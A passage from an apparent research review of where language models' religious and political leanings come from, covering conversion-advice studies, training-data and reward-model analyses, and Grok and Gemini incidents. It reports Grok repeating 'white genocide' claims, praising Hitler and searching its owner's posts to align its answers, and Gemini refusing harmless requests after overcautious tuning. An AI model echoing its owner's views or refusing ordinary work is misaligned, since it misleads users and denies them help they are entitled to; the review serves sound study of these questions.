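| C | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1 |

The asymmetry is (1.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 1. The signed differences always add up to zero because each move counts once as joining and once as leaving, so a model can favor one category only by disfavoring others. The categories include atheism and agnosticism, so the test can show whether models prefer unbelief.

On average, the models favored Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavored Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model encouraged leaving were about twice as high for atheism as for Catholicism. This doesn't fit well with the theory that secular developers pass their unbelief on to their models. However, models often supported joining atheism and agnosticism as well as leaving them, so a ranking based only on support for joining could place both much higher. That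 may be why Christianity Daily reported that the models most favored agnosticism. Unlike the average model, Grok 4.20 favored joining atheism and agnosticism over leaving them.

All 20 models supported joining Catholicism more than leaving it, and leaving Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining. Facts about the religions may explain part of this. When a Protestant asked about becoming a Jehovah's Witness, GPT-5.4 warned of pressure to conform and the shunning of people who leave. A friend with no religious preference might give the same warning. Israelsen and colleagues accept that some asymmetries may reflect a religion's demands or its openness to converts, and they don't call every asymmetry a bias.

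Models disagreed about many of the other religions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favored Buddhism, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models strongly disfavored it, so Buddhism looks neutral in the average. The researchers divided the variation in scores as follows:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The religion left and the religion joined, each counted separately | 30.2% |
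| Some models being more encouraging than others overall | 14.8% |
| Models treating particular religions differently | 21.1% |
| Everything else, including chance | 34.0% |

Israelsen and colleagues argue that the two shares involving the model, which total more than 35%, are unlikely to come from pretraining data alone, and they infer that post-training plays a crucial role. But one of those shares, the 14.8%, reflects how readily a model encourages any change of religion, which has little to do with religion itself. Anthropic's models discouraged such changes on average, while the others tended to encourage them. Post-training could well explain that difference, since it affects how far an assistant goes along with its user's plans.

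The 21.1% figure is stronger evidence that the models' religious preferences differ than of why they differ. The companies' pretraining data also differed, and the researchers tested only finished models, not base models.

According to BYU, models from Anthropic and Meta showed the least bias and Grok the most. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion unusually often when users hadn't raised it, but treated religions especially unevenly when they had. Simply training a model to mention religion more often might not make it fairer to believers.

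### Possible causes of the omission

Most models mention religion at similarly low rates, but their preferences between religions vary. The two patterns may have different causes, and the low rate of mentions is more likely than the preferences to come from something that companies share.

Web text may explain why the models seldom mention religion. Health services, therapists and advice websites usually write for readers of any religion, and a model that imitates them would recommend counseling more often than confession. Researchers could test this by having people answer the 150 questions, then counting mentions of religion in those answers and in base models' continuations of advice articles. If only one human answer in ten mentioned religion, the models would be behaving much like the people they learned from, regardless of what those people said in a survey that they expected.

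Caution about preaching would also lead a model to leave out religion, but such a model should mention it far more often once a user says that she goes to Mass every week. A model that leaves out religion because its training data rarely included it in advice about grief would probably change less. Wingate and colleagues suggest studying how models adapt to users known to be religious.

Models' silence about religion doesn't have to come from an assumption that users are unbelievers. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) had four models invent profiles of people. Given only hints of a person's gender, GPT-4o mini made 86% of the women and 54% of the men Christian. However, these models are now old, and inventing a character is different from advising a user.

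Company specifications may affect model answers through what they omit. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mentions of religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution. Omitting a subject leaves other influences on the model unchecked, though it does not itself push the model in any direction. A general instruction that doesn't mention religion can also affect how a model discusses it. Claude's constitution calls for professional reticence about political opinions, and a model trained on that might become equally reticent about prayer. A company could test for these effects by adding a sentence on religious resources to its specification, repeating the training and measuring how the model's answers change.

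The remaining explanation is that staff or raters are secular and prefer secular answers. There is little evidence about developers' religion, and OpenAI's raters in 2022 may have been more religious than its staff. Companies in several countries also produced models with similarly low rates, which counts against the idea that each model follows its developers' beliefs, unless developers everywhere are about equally secular. To test whether raters have an effect, researchers could show religious and nonreligious people pairs of answers that are identical except for a sentence suggesting that the user talk to a member of the clergy, then tune separate copies of one model on each group's choices.

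*Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), an evangelical evaluation of 46 models, reports that Chinese models no longer outperform Silicon Valley models on theological reliability. Their earlier lead is hard to attribute to the faith of Chinese engineers. Although a model that knows theology may not volunteer it, this is another reason not to infer a model's religious behavior from its developers' presumed beliefs.

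### Whether a secular answer is neutral

Wingate and colleagues argue that "secularism is not necessarily neutrality". They draw on symbolic annihilation, the idea from media research that audiences may come to treat a group as though it did not exist if it rarely appears in the media. About three quarters of the world's population identifies with a religion, and many people rely on it when they grieve or need to forgive. An assistant that leaves religion out of conversations about grief or forgiveness could gradually make it seem irrelevant to them.

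Their argument is most persuasive when an answer lists people to turn to. Wingate told Axios that models encourage users to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to religious leaders. Such a list already favors some sources of help over others, and a model could add clergy in a few words without asserting that any religion is true.

Defenders of the secular default can reply that advice about how to apologize works for Christians, Muslims and atheists, and believers can add whatever their religion teaches. Every answer leaves out nearly everything that someone might consider relevant. Mentioning one religion would favor it, and mentioning all of them would make the advice hard to find. A grieving atheist might also find a suggestion to pray insulting. The conversion study raises the practical worry that models that talk more about religion would have more opportunities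 to favor one faith over another.

Users who want a religious answer can also ask for one, and many do. Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026) takes its figure from OpenAI, which said 45% of the searches concerned Islam and 34% Christianity. Graham and Noble found that models' scores on ethics changed significantly when a question included words such as "according to Christianity". This supports the view that users can get a different answer by asking, though those who never think to ask will not know how the answer would have differed. It also suggests that the default answer is not simply a common core to which a Christian could add.

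Wingate and colleagues want models to recognize when religion is relevant, and then offer it as one possibility or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective. This seems reasonable for questions about grief or guilt, but less so for questions about the age of the universe. A company would still have to decide when religion is relevant, and people with different religious views will often disagree about that.

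Religious people do not all want the same thing from AI. Slides from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) list several possible aims, including supporting people in their religious identity and protecting religious freedom. These aims conflict when a young woman asks an AI whether to leave her parents' faith. In a Sinai and Synapses interview with Wingate, the host objected that the universities were treating religion as a special interest seeking better treatment, when it could speak for humanity as a whole.

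Some developers have responded by building chatbots for a single faith. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes hyder.ai, which answers from Shia Islamic sources and aims to tell users where scholars disagree. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion, told Brown that such systems raise a separate question of authority, because whoever trains them shapes how users understand the tradition. Users of a Shia chatbot at least know which religion they are consulting, though its developers must still decide which scholars to include.

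## Which training stage and which developer a model's views come from

A test of a finished assistant can't show whether its habits came from web text or from the company's later training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that the political positions in training documents matched those of most base models, before any post-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions and concluded that biases for and against countries begin in post-training. Both findings may be right, because the two papers studied different views in different models.

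### The political content of training data

Ceron and colleagues chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open model families whose training data don't overlap. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
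|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Few documents took a political side, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The imbalance was largest in OLMo 3's example answers, with 3,289 left-leaning and 523 right-leaning. It was smallest in the midtraining data, which the developers had filtered more heavily than the main corpus. For OLMo 3 at least, selecting high-quality text doesn't seem to have made the data more left-leaning.

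Some of the labels are wrong. The language models correctly labeled 75% of the right-leaning articles in a set of news articles that people had classified, but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. The models' instructions could also cause errors in the other direction, because they listed "estate tax", the legal name of a US tax, as a sign of left-leaning text. As a check, the team counted articles from known news outlets in Dolma 3 and found more than five times as many from left-leaning outlets as from right-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets on its list leaned left, and the team counted only articles that the language models had already labeled as partisan.

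Ceron and colleagues then compared the policy positions in the data with those of the models on eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. Each model responded to each of 239 statements from European voting guides 2,160 times, with varied wording. The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to classify which policies the documents supported or opposed. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean the model's positions rise and fall exactly in line with those in the data. The correlation was already about 0.91 for the OLMo 3 base model, and it was 0.96 after training on example answers. Pythia's correlation was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, and many of its answers were invalid.

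With only eight issues, a broad resemblance is enough to produce a high correlation. The pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own dataset, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate at 0.71 or more with the other dataset, even if it was not trained on any of that other dataset. The result fits the idea that models learn their politics from the web, but any other influence that favored welfare and opposed limits on migration would produce a similar correlation.

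*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) provides experimental evidence that training text affects a model's political lean. The researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-8B, on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, and kept everything else the same. In simulated debates, the Wikipedia copy adopted left-leaning users' views 13.1 percentage points more often than right-leaning users' views. For the Grokipedia copy, the difference was −1.2 points. Changing only the training text can therefore remove a lean, though this extra training gave a single encyclopedia far more influence than it would have among trillions of tokens of web text.

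### Base models and their post-trained versions

Bladon and Bent tested seven base models, each alongside its post-trained version. Three of the pairs came from Mistral, Meta and Google, and four from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI. All the models were small, with roughly seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The models judged invented conflicts between two real countries. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, killing the crew. The models had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' order and roles. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models usually chose a different country for each question, as they would if they had a real preference.

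They measured how far each model favored China in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that it chose China over the other country. Zero means no preference, and 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favor. The Chinese models scored as follows in English:

| Developer and model | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
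| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen went from nearly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favor. The three Western models moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved toward their developer's side. Only Qwen clearly favored China after post-training.

Seven companies are too few for a firm conclusion about nationality. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would happen 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A t-test, which also uses how far each model moved, gives p = 0.032, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

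The lower figure depends on two doubtful cases. GLM's base model was already strongly against China and treated countries much less evenly than the other base models did, perhaps because Zhipu had trained it on instructions. Without GLM, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Mistral's base model assigned only 0.04% of its probability to the two permitted answers, so its measured preference comes from a tiny part of its predictions. Without either model, the p-value is about 0.17.

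It is also unclear how far the Western models favored their own countries. Mistral is a French company, but its post-trained model disfavored France in English (−1.46) and favored it only in French (+0.45). The Western models preferred Indonesia, Canada and Australia to China more strongly than they preferred the United States to China. One wouldn't expect this if American staff had passed on loyalty to the United States.

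Qwen's change is the most convincing single result, because both versions gave almost all their probability to the permitted answers. The preference persisted when the wording changed, and an instruction to be neutral removed only about half of it. Among invented countries, Qwen most favored the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and least favored "Bretherland". But when it explained its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering, its score fell to +0.84, and it chose China about as often as the other country. A forced choice may therefore exaggerate the preference a user would notice.

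### How both findings can be true

Web text contains many arguments for welfare and environmental protection, and a base model can learn to favor both by imitating those arguments. Web text probably contains little about whether Canada or Indonesia would be more justified in an invented border dispute. A base model may have no consistent answer to that question until it learns to make such judgments in post-training.

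The two methods also give different results for a weak lean. Correlation measures the pattern across issues and ignores its strength, so a base model that leans only slightly in the same directions as its data can still score highly. Bladon and Bent measured strength, so an equally slight lean would look almost neutral by their method. OLMo 3's positions leaned the same way at every stage Ceron and colleagues tested and differed only in strength.

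OLMo 3's midtraining may also have given its base model some of an assistant's habits. Testing the country scenarios on its published checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, would show when those preferences appear, and Bladon and Bent recommend such a test.

Post-training also works through data, although their title contrasts humans with data. The most one-sided documents that Ceron and colleagues found were example answers, and people decide what goes into both pre-training and post-training datasets.

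Post-training can also make a model less partisan. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model called abortion access a right but said that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster. The post-trained model described the arguments or the policy neutrally. A base model like this mostly imitates whoever might have written the sentence, rather than holding one political view.

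Tam also measured a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguishes Democratic from Republican politicians' tweets. Post-training reduced the range of scores from 1.75 to 0.40 but did not remove the pattern. In earlier work, artificially strengthening the pattern made the post-trained model produce more partisan text. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the model's knowledge of partisanship in place but mostly stops it from affecting the output. She learned the pattern from the post-trained model, so the base model's scores don't reliably show which party a text favors.

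*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found a similar move toward neutrality when it tested models on politicians' social media posts. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% in a Gemma model, from 0% to 11.4% in a Llama model, and from 5.1% to 16.2% in a Qwen model. Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 finding that OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberals may therefore be a poor guide to companies' current post-training.

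### What example answers and ratings change

Raters' influence depends on which part of post-training sets a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

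Training on example answers had a large, early effect. The researchers trained one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. The model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all within the first 9% of training. When trained on Alpaca, a set of artificially generated exercises, the same model instead became 15 points more supportive of immigration. Both changes were in line with the training data, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

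Both datasets exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so developers who train on them can change a model's position on immigration without meaning to. WildChat's answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A developer in another country that trains on these answers may copy the results of OpenAI's choices, whatever its own staff believe.

Preference tuning on two popular public datasets had less effect. Tuning on one of them, which contains judgments by Anthropic's crowdworkers from 2022, left a model's positions on abortion almost unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style, tone or length. When two answers take the same position on abortion, raters can't pass on their own views about it by choosing between them.

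But the effect wasn't always small. On climate change, one tuning method raised the share of supportive answers by 27 percentage points, more than Alpaca changed the Llama model's support for immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues then made 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides, and marked one side as preferred. DPO raised a model's support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers supported it, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when they opposed it, because the model had started out giving few opposing answers. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model in either direction, though the model changed more when the penalty for drifting from its starting point was weaker. The two methods are equivalent in theory, but an engineer's choice of method and settings may determine whether raters' values have any effect.

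Preference tuning matters more for some other traits. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested OLMo 3.1 at each stage and found that a preference for harmless options appeared only at the preference-tuning stage (DPO). A related reasoning model went through the same stages but didn't acquire this preference. Its preference data compared the quality of reasoning, while the first model's compared chat replies. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation that the effect of preference tuning depends on how the answers in each pair differ.

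### What reward models favor

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so its scores may reflect that model's biases as well as raters' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

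Across the ten models, those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models. In the tuning formula, the base model therefore influences the reward as well as setting the old odds.

More ratings can weaken this inheritance. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference between the Llama and Gemma models shrank substantially only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a Qwen-based model still differed from both at that point. A company that starts from another company's base model may therefore need many ratings before its own raters' preferences outweigh the tendencies inherited from the base model. These tests mostly used one-word answers,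 and a preference for love over freedom doesn't place a model politically on the left or the right.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) also found a strong influence from pretraining. The researchers swapped the example answers used to finetune two models and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number affect an estimate. The biases followed the pretrained model more than the example answers. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, political positions followed the example answers, but they did not try to separate the effects of pretraining. Cognitive biases and political positions may also form at different stages.

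Studies of political opinions in reward models have produced conflicting results. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions of seven open reward models with those of the 60 US groups in OpinionQA. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, unlike OpenAI's tuned models in 2023. The reward models ranked the groups fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

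Elle's method may explain part of the difference. She converted reward scores into percentages to compare them with survey answers, but reward scores have no natural scale. If a model's scores are close together, the percentages are almost equal, so a reward model with no opinions would seem closest to groups whose members are evenly divided.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, compared reward models' scores for 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three open reward models they tested, which developers had trained on ordinary preference data, gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The models differed in size, data and training method, so the test can't show which of these caused the lean.

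### Truthfulness as an explanation

Fulay and colleagues also tested whether training for accuracy could cause a political lean. They trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets: science questions, claims about facts on Wikipedia, questions designed to draw out false answers, and simple model-written facts. They trained three sizes of model on each dataset, and 11 of the 12 resulting models gave higher average scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones. Larger models usually leaned further left.

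Political content made up about 2% of one factual dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed what they found before training. To check whether true statements and left-leaning ones simply shared a writing style, they also trained a basic model that considers only short sequences of words. Style seemed to explain the lean for the model-written facts but not for the other three datasets.

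If accuracy caused the lean, it should be largest on topics where one political side more often rejects well-supported findings, such as climate change. In the models trained on facts, the lean on climate was not reliably different from the overall lean. The lean was largest on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. On the death penalty and taxes, the models favored right-leaning statements.

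Fulay and colleagues do not identify the cause of the lean. Another possibility is that base models associate left-leaning statements with the kinds of text that usually contain facts, such as encyclopedias and textbooks. Training reward models to prefer true statements would then raise the scores of left-leaning ones, whether or not they are true. Researchers could test this by training another set of reward models to prefer false statements and seeing whether the lean reverses. They should also check the political statements, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made one side's more convincing.

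### Models from different countries

If developers' worldviews affect their models, companies in different societies should produce models with different views. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, using 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported. In a new conversation, they then gave the same model each description and asked it to rate how positively the writer seemed to regard the person.

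This avoids asking a model for its opinions directly and is closer to how people use chatbots. But because each model rated its own text, two models could write equally favorable descriptions and score them differently. Some regions also had few models. The Arab group had two, one with only nine billion parameters.

Western models were relatively positive about figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Russian models were more favorable to those associated with nationalization and sympathy for Russia. Differences were especially clear between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

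The same model's views also changed with the language of the question, and the differences between languages resembled those between regions. Part of what looks like a developer's ideology may therefore come from the texts available in a language.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favorable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive values. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. Because many Anthropic employees donate to Democrats, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models reflect their creators' politics.

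Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favorable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model. In Bladon and Bent's test, however, Qwen was the only model that clearly favored China. The results are compatible because Bladon and Bent didn't test Baidu's model. They also used a much smaller version of Qwen and a different task.

### What a developer's country stands for

Neither Buyl and colleagues nor Bladon and Bent measured the worldview of any employee or rater. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) quotes Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, as saying that the models' viewpoints align with "what are commonly perceived to be the ideological views of their creators". Public perception of Alibaba or Google is poor evidence of what the people who train their models believe, especially because the industry recruits across borders.

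Laws also differ between countries. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Engineers at those companies have to follow the rules whatever their own politics. Markets may matter as well. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for Chinese users, while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well on international leaderboards.

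Governments can also influence models through the web, without instructing any developer. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models were more favorable to governments in the languages of places with less media freedom, though that comparison alone doesn't establish the cause. When a language has little text online, state media can make up a large share of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media supplies up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A developer in any country who trains a model on Uyghur web text may therefore give it the Chinese state's views.

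*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so Russian web pages don't reflect freely expressed opinion. They also cite decisions by Latvia's media regulator to block Russian state-controlled sites. The developers' political judgment, European regulation and the choice of data would all influence the model's views in the same direction, so researchers can't tell from the finished model how much each contributed.

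The published version of Buyl's study, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, acknowledges that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, and that these effects are hard to separate. Post-training also has several parts, and Bladon and Bent could not tell which one changed Qwen, or whether Alibaba intended the change. To isolate the effect of staff worldviews, researchers would need to compare teams that work under the same laws, serve the same users and start from the same base model. They would also need to ask the staff and the models the same questions.

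## Cases in which company decisions changed a model's views or language

When a company changes a model on a known date, outsiders can compare the answers before and after, and the company sometimes explains what it did. xAI's chatbot Grok offers the most evidence of this kind, because its owner, Elon Musk, often announces what he wants changed.

### Grok's tutors and instructions

According to PolitiFact, Musk wanted Grok to be an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, based on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees, reported that xAI told its raters, whom it calls "tutors", to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also reported that xAI trained Grok on questions such as whether it is possible to be racist against white people. According to CBS News, the company's onboarding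 documents also said that Grok shouldn't claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Tutors had to judge when this applied, and xAI had already warned them about one side's errors.

The documents establish what xAI wanted from its tutors, but outsiders can't tell how far the tutors' ratings moved Grok. The system prompt is easier to study. xAI can rewrite it quickly, and after an incident in May 2025 the company published the text. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes several changes and what followed:

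| Date in 2025 | Change to the system prompt | Grok's answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May | An employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok repeated such claims in public until xAI disabled the text |
| July 6 | xAI asked for "politically incorrect" answers | Grok associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016, a question it had declined to answer in May |
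| July 11 | xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" mainstream media | Grok said there are only two genders, three days after calling the number "potentially infinite" |

Some changes to Grok followed Musk's complaints. In June, he accused it of "parroting legacy media" on political violence and promised to fix it. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning", and WBUR (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates. A single answer can change by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a switch to one of Musk's own concerns just after he promised a change.

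The New York Times also tested the prompts more systematically by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By July 11, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that about a third of the answers had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

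That count is weaker evidence of a general shift than the headline suggests. Suppose that 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each answer were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The comparison with a version of Grok for businesses, which ran without xAI's editorial instructions, is more informative. That version's answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, so the instructions seem to account for much of the slant in the public version.

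xAI did not intend everything that its instructions caused. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces the company's explanation. Its engineers ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time, and blamed three lines of the instructions. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. None of the three asked for antisemitism, and two didn't mention politics at all. xAI ran the right kind of experiment, though its statement is the only evidence of the result. A week later, the company restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

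According to xAI, one person was able to change Grok on each of two occasions. In February 2025, somebody altered Grok's prompt to shield Musk and Donald Trump from claims that they spread misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said that reviewers had missed the change. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI called a second change, in May, an "unauthorized modification" that broke its rules. A company has a reason to blame an individual for an embarrassing instruction, so these accounts are better evidence of how easily staff could edit the prompt than of who wanted the edits.

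Musk's views also influenced Grok's answers in a way that xAI says it didn't plan. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or Musk. xAI then added an instruction to answer from independent analysis.

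Outsiders can detect such edits even when a company doesn't announce them. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, collected two batches of answers to the same general questions, converted them into numerical representations of their meaning, and measured how similar the batches were. They then shuffled the answers between batches many times to see how often chance alone produced a difference that large. In a trial based on Grok 4's real system prompt, the method detected all 37 changes and reported none in the 13 cases where nothing had changed. The method can detect a change in the answers, but not whether they moved left or right.

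### Grok in 2026

Later versions of Grok differ in how they treat liberals and conservatives. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested Grok with simulated users who revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each political identity with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July. An AI judge scored Grok's positions from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10 (most supportive).

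When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with both sides, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones, where higher scores are more liberal. Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberals but still agreed with conservatives. It averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with liberals at the three points in the conversation, and 0.83 with strong conservatives. This change barely shows in the overall averages, which are 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3 if refusals count as a neutral 5.

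Some of Grok 3's averages rest on few answers because it usually declined to take a position, and it took one with strongly conservative users only twice. Timoneda notes that the change fits Musk's public statements, but outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it or caused it by accident while changing something else. The evidence here is weaker than for the 2025 prompts, which are public and which reporters could rerun.

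Grokipedia, which Grok writes, gives a way to look for Musk's more specific interests. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of US politicians with Wikipedia's, using a classifier that estimates whether the author of each sentence supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies were further right on Grokipedia, while Democrats' hardly moved on average. For politicians with voting records in Congress, the pattern in November followed a simple line:

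shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × conservatism of voting record

Voting-record scores range from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, so Grokipedia moves the most liberal politicians left and conservatives right. Koch and Posztos conclude that it stretches the political spectrum rather than favoring a party, perhaps because the model describes each politician in the voice of his or her supporters. However, the stretch is not centered, since a politician with a score of zero moves right by 0.067. The classifier also can't distinguish an author who takes a conservative's side from one who describes conservative positions at length.

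Musk's political spending had no clear effect on the biographies. Those of 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. Modest favoritism would be hard to detect in groups this small, but the result rules out an extra shift more than half the size of the other Republicans' shift. An owner can change a model's general politics without anyone making it favor his allies in particular.

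### Gemini's images

In February 2024, users found that a decision Google had made about diversity led Gemini's image generator to draw Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google stopped the feature from drawing people three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, admitted on the company's behalf that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive".

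Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes two causes Google gave for the problem. Google had tuned the model to show a wide range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so the model overcompensated. The model had also become "way more cautious" over time and refused harmless requests.

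Google's admission makes it fairly certain that tuning caused the images, although the company didn't publish an experiment that outsiders could repeat. The link to staff worldviews is less certain. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, AI practitioners prioritized fairness and inclusiveness more often than the US public did, so a team of practitioners might well want images of diverse people. But a company with customers on every continent would also have a commercial reason to want them. Presumably nobody at Google wanted images of racially diverse Nazis, so those images didn't match the views of the staff who tuned the model.

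A team with more varied politics might have thought to test historical requests before launch, but no evidence shows that it would. In a note to staff reviewed by NPR (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed remedies including new product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing. These would help whether the cause was a shared blind spot or haste.

### "Delve" and raters' English

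The popular explanation for ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" is that it was an unintended result of companies outsourcing feedback work to Africa. In an April 2024 Guardian column, republished by AOL as *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, Alex Hern wrote that the word is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He argued that this outsourcing led ChatGPT to write "slightly like an African".

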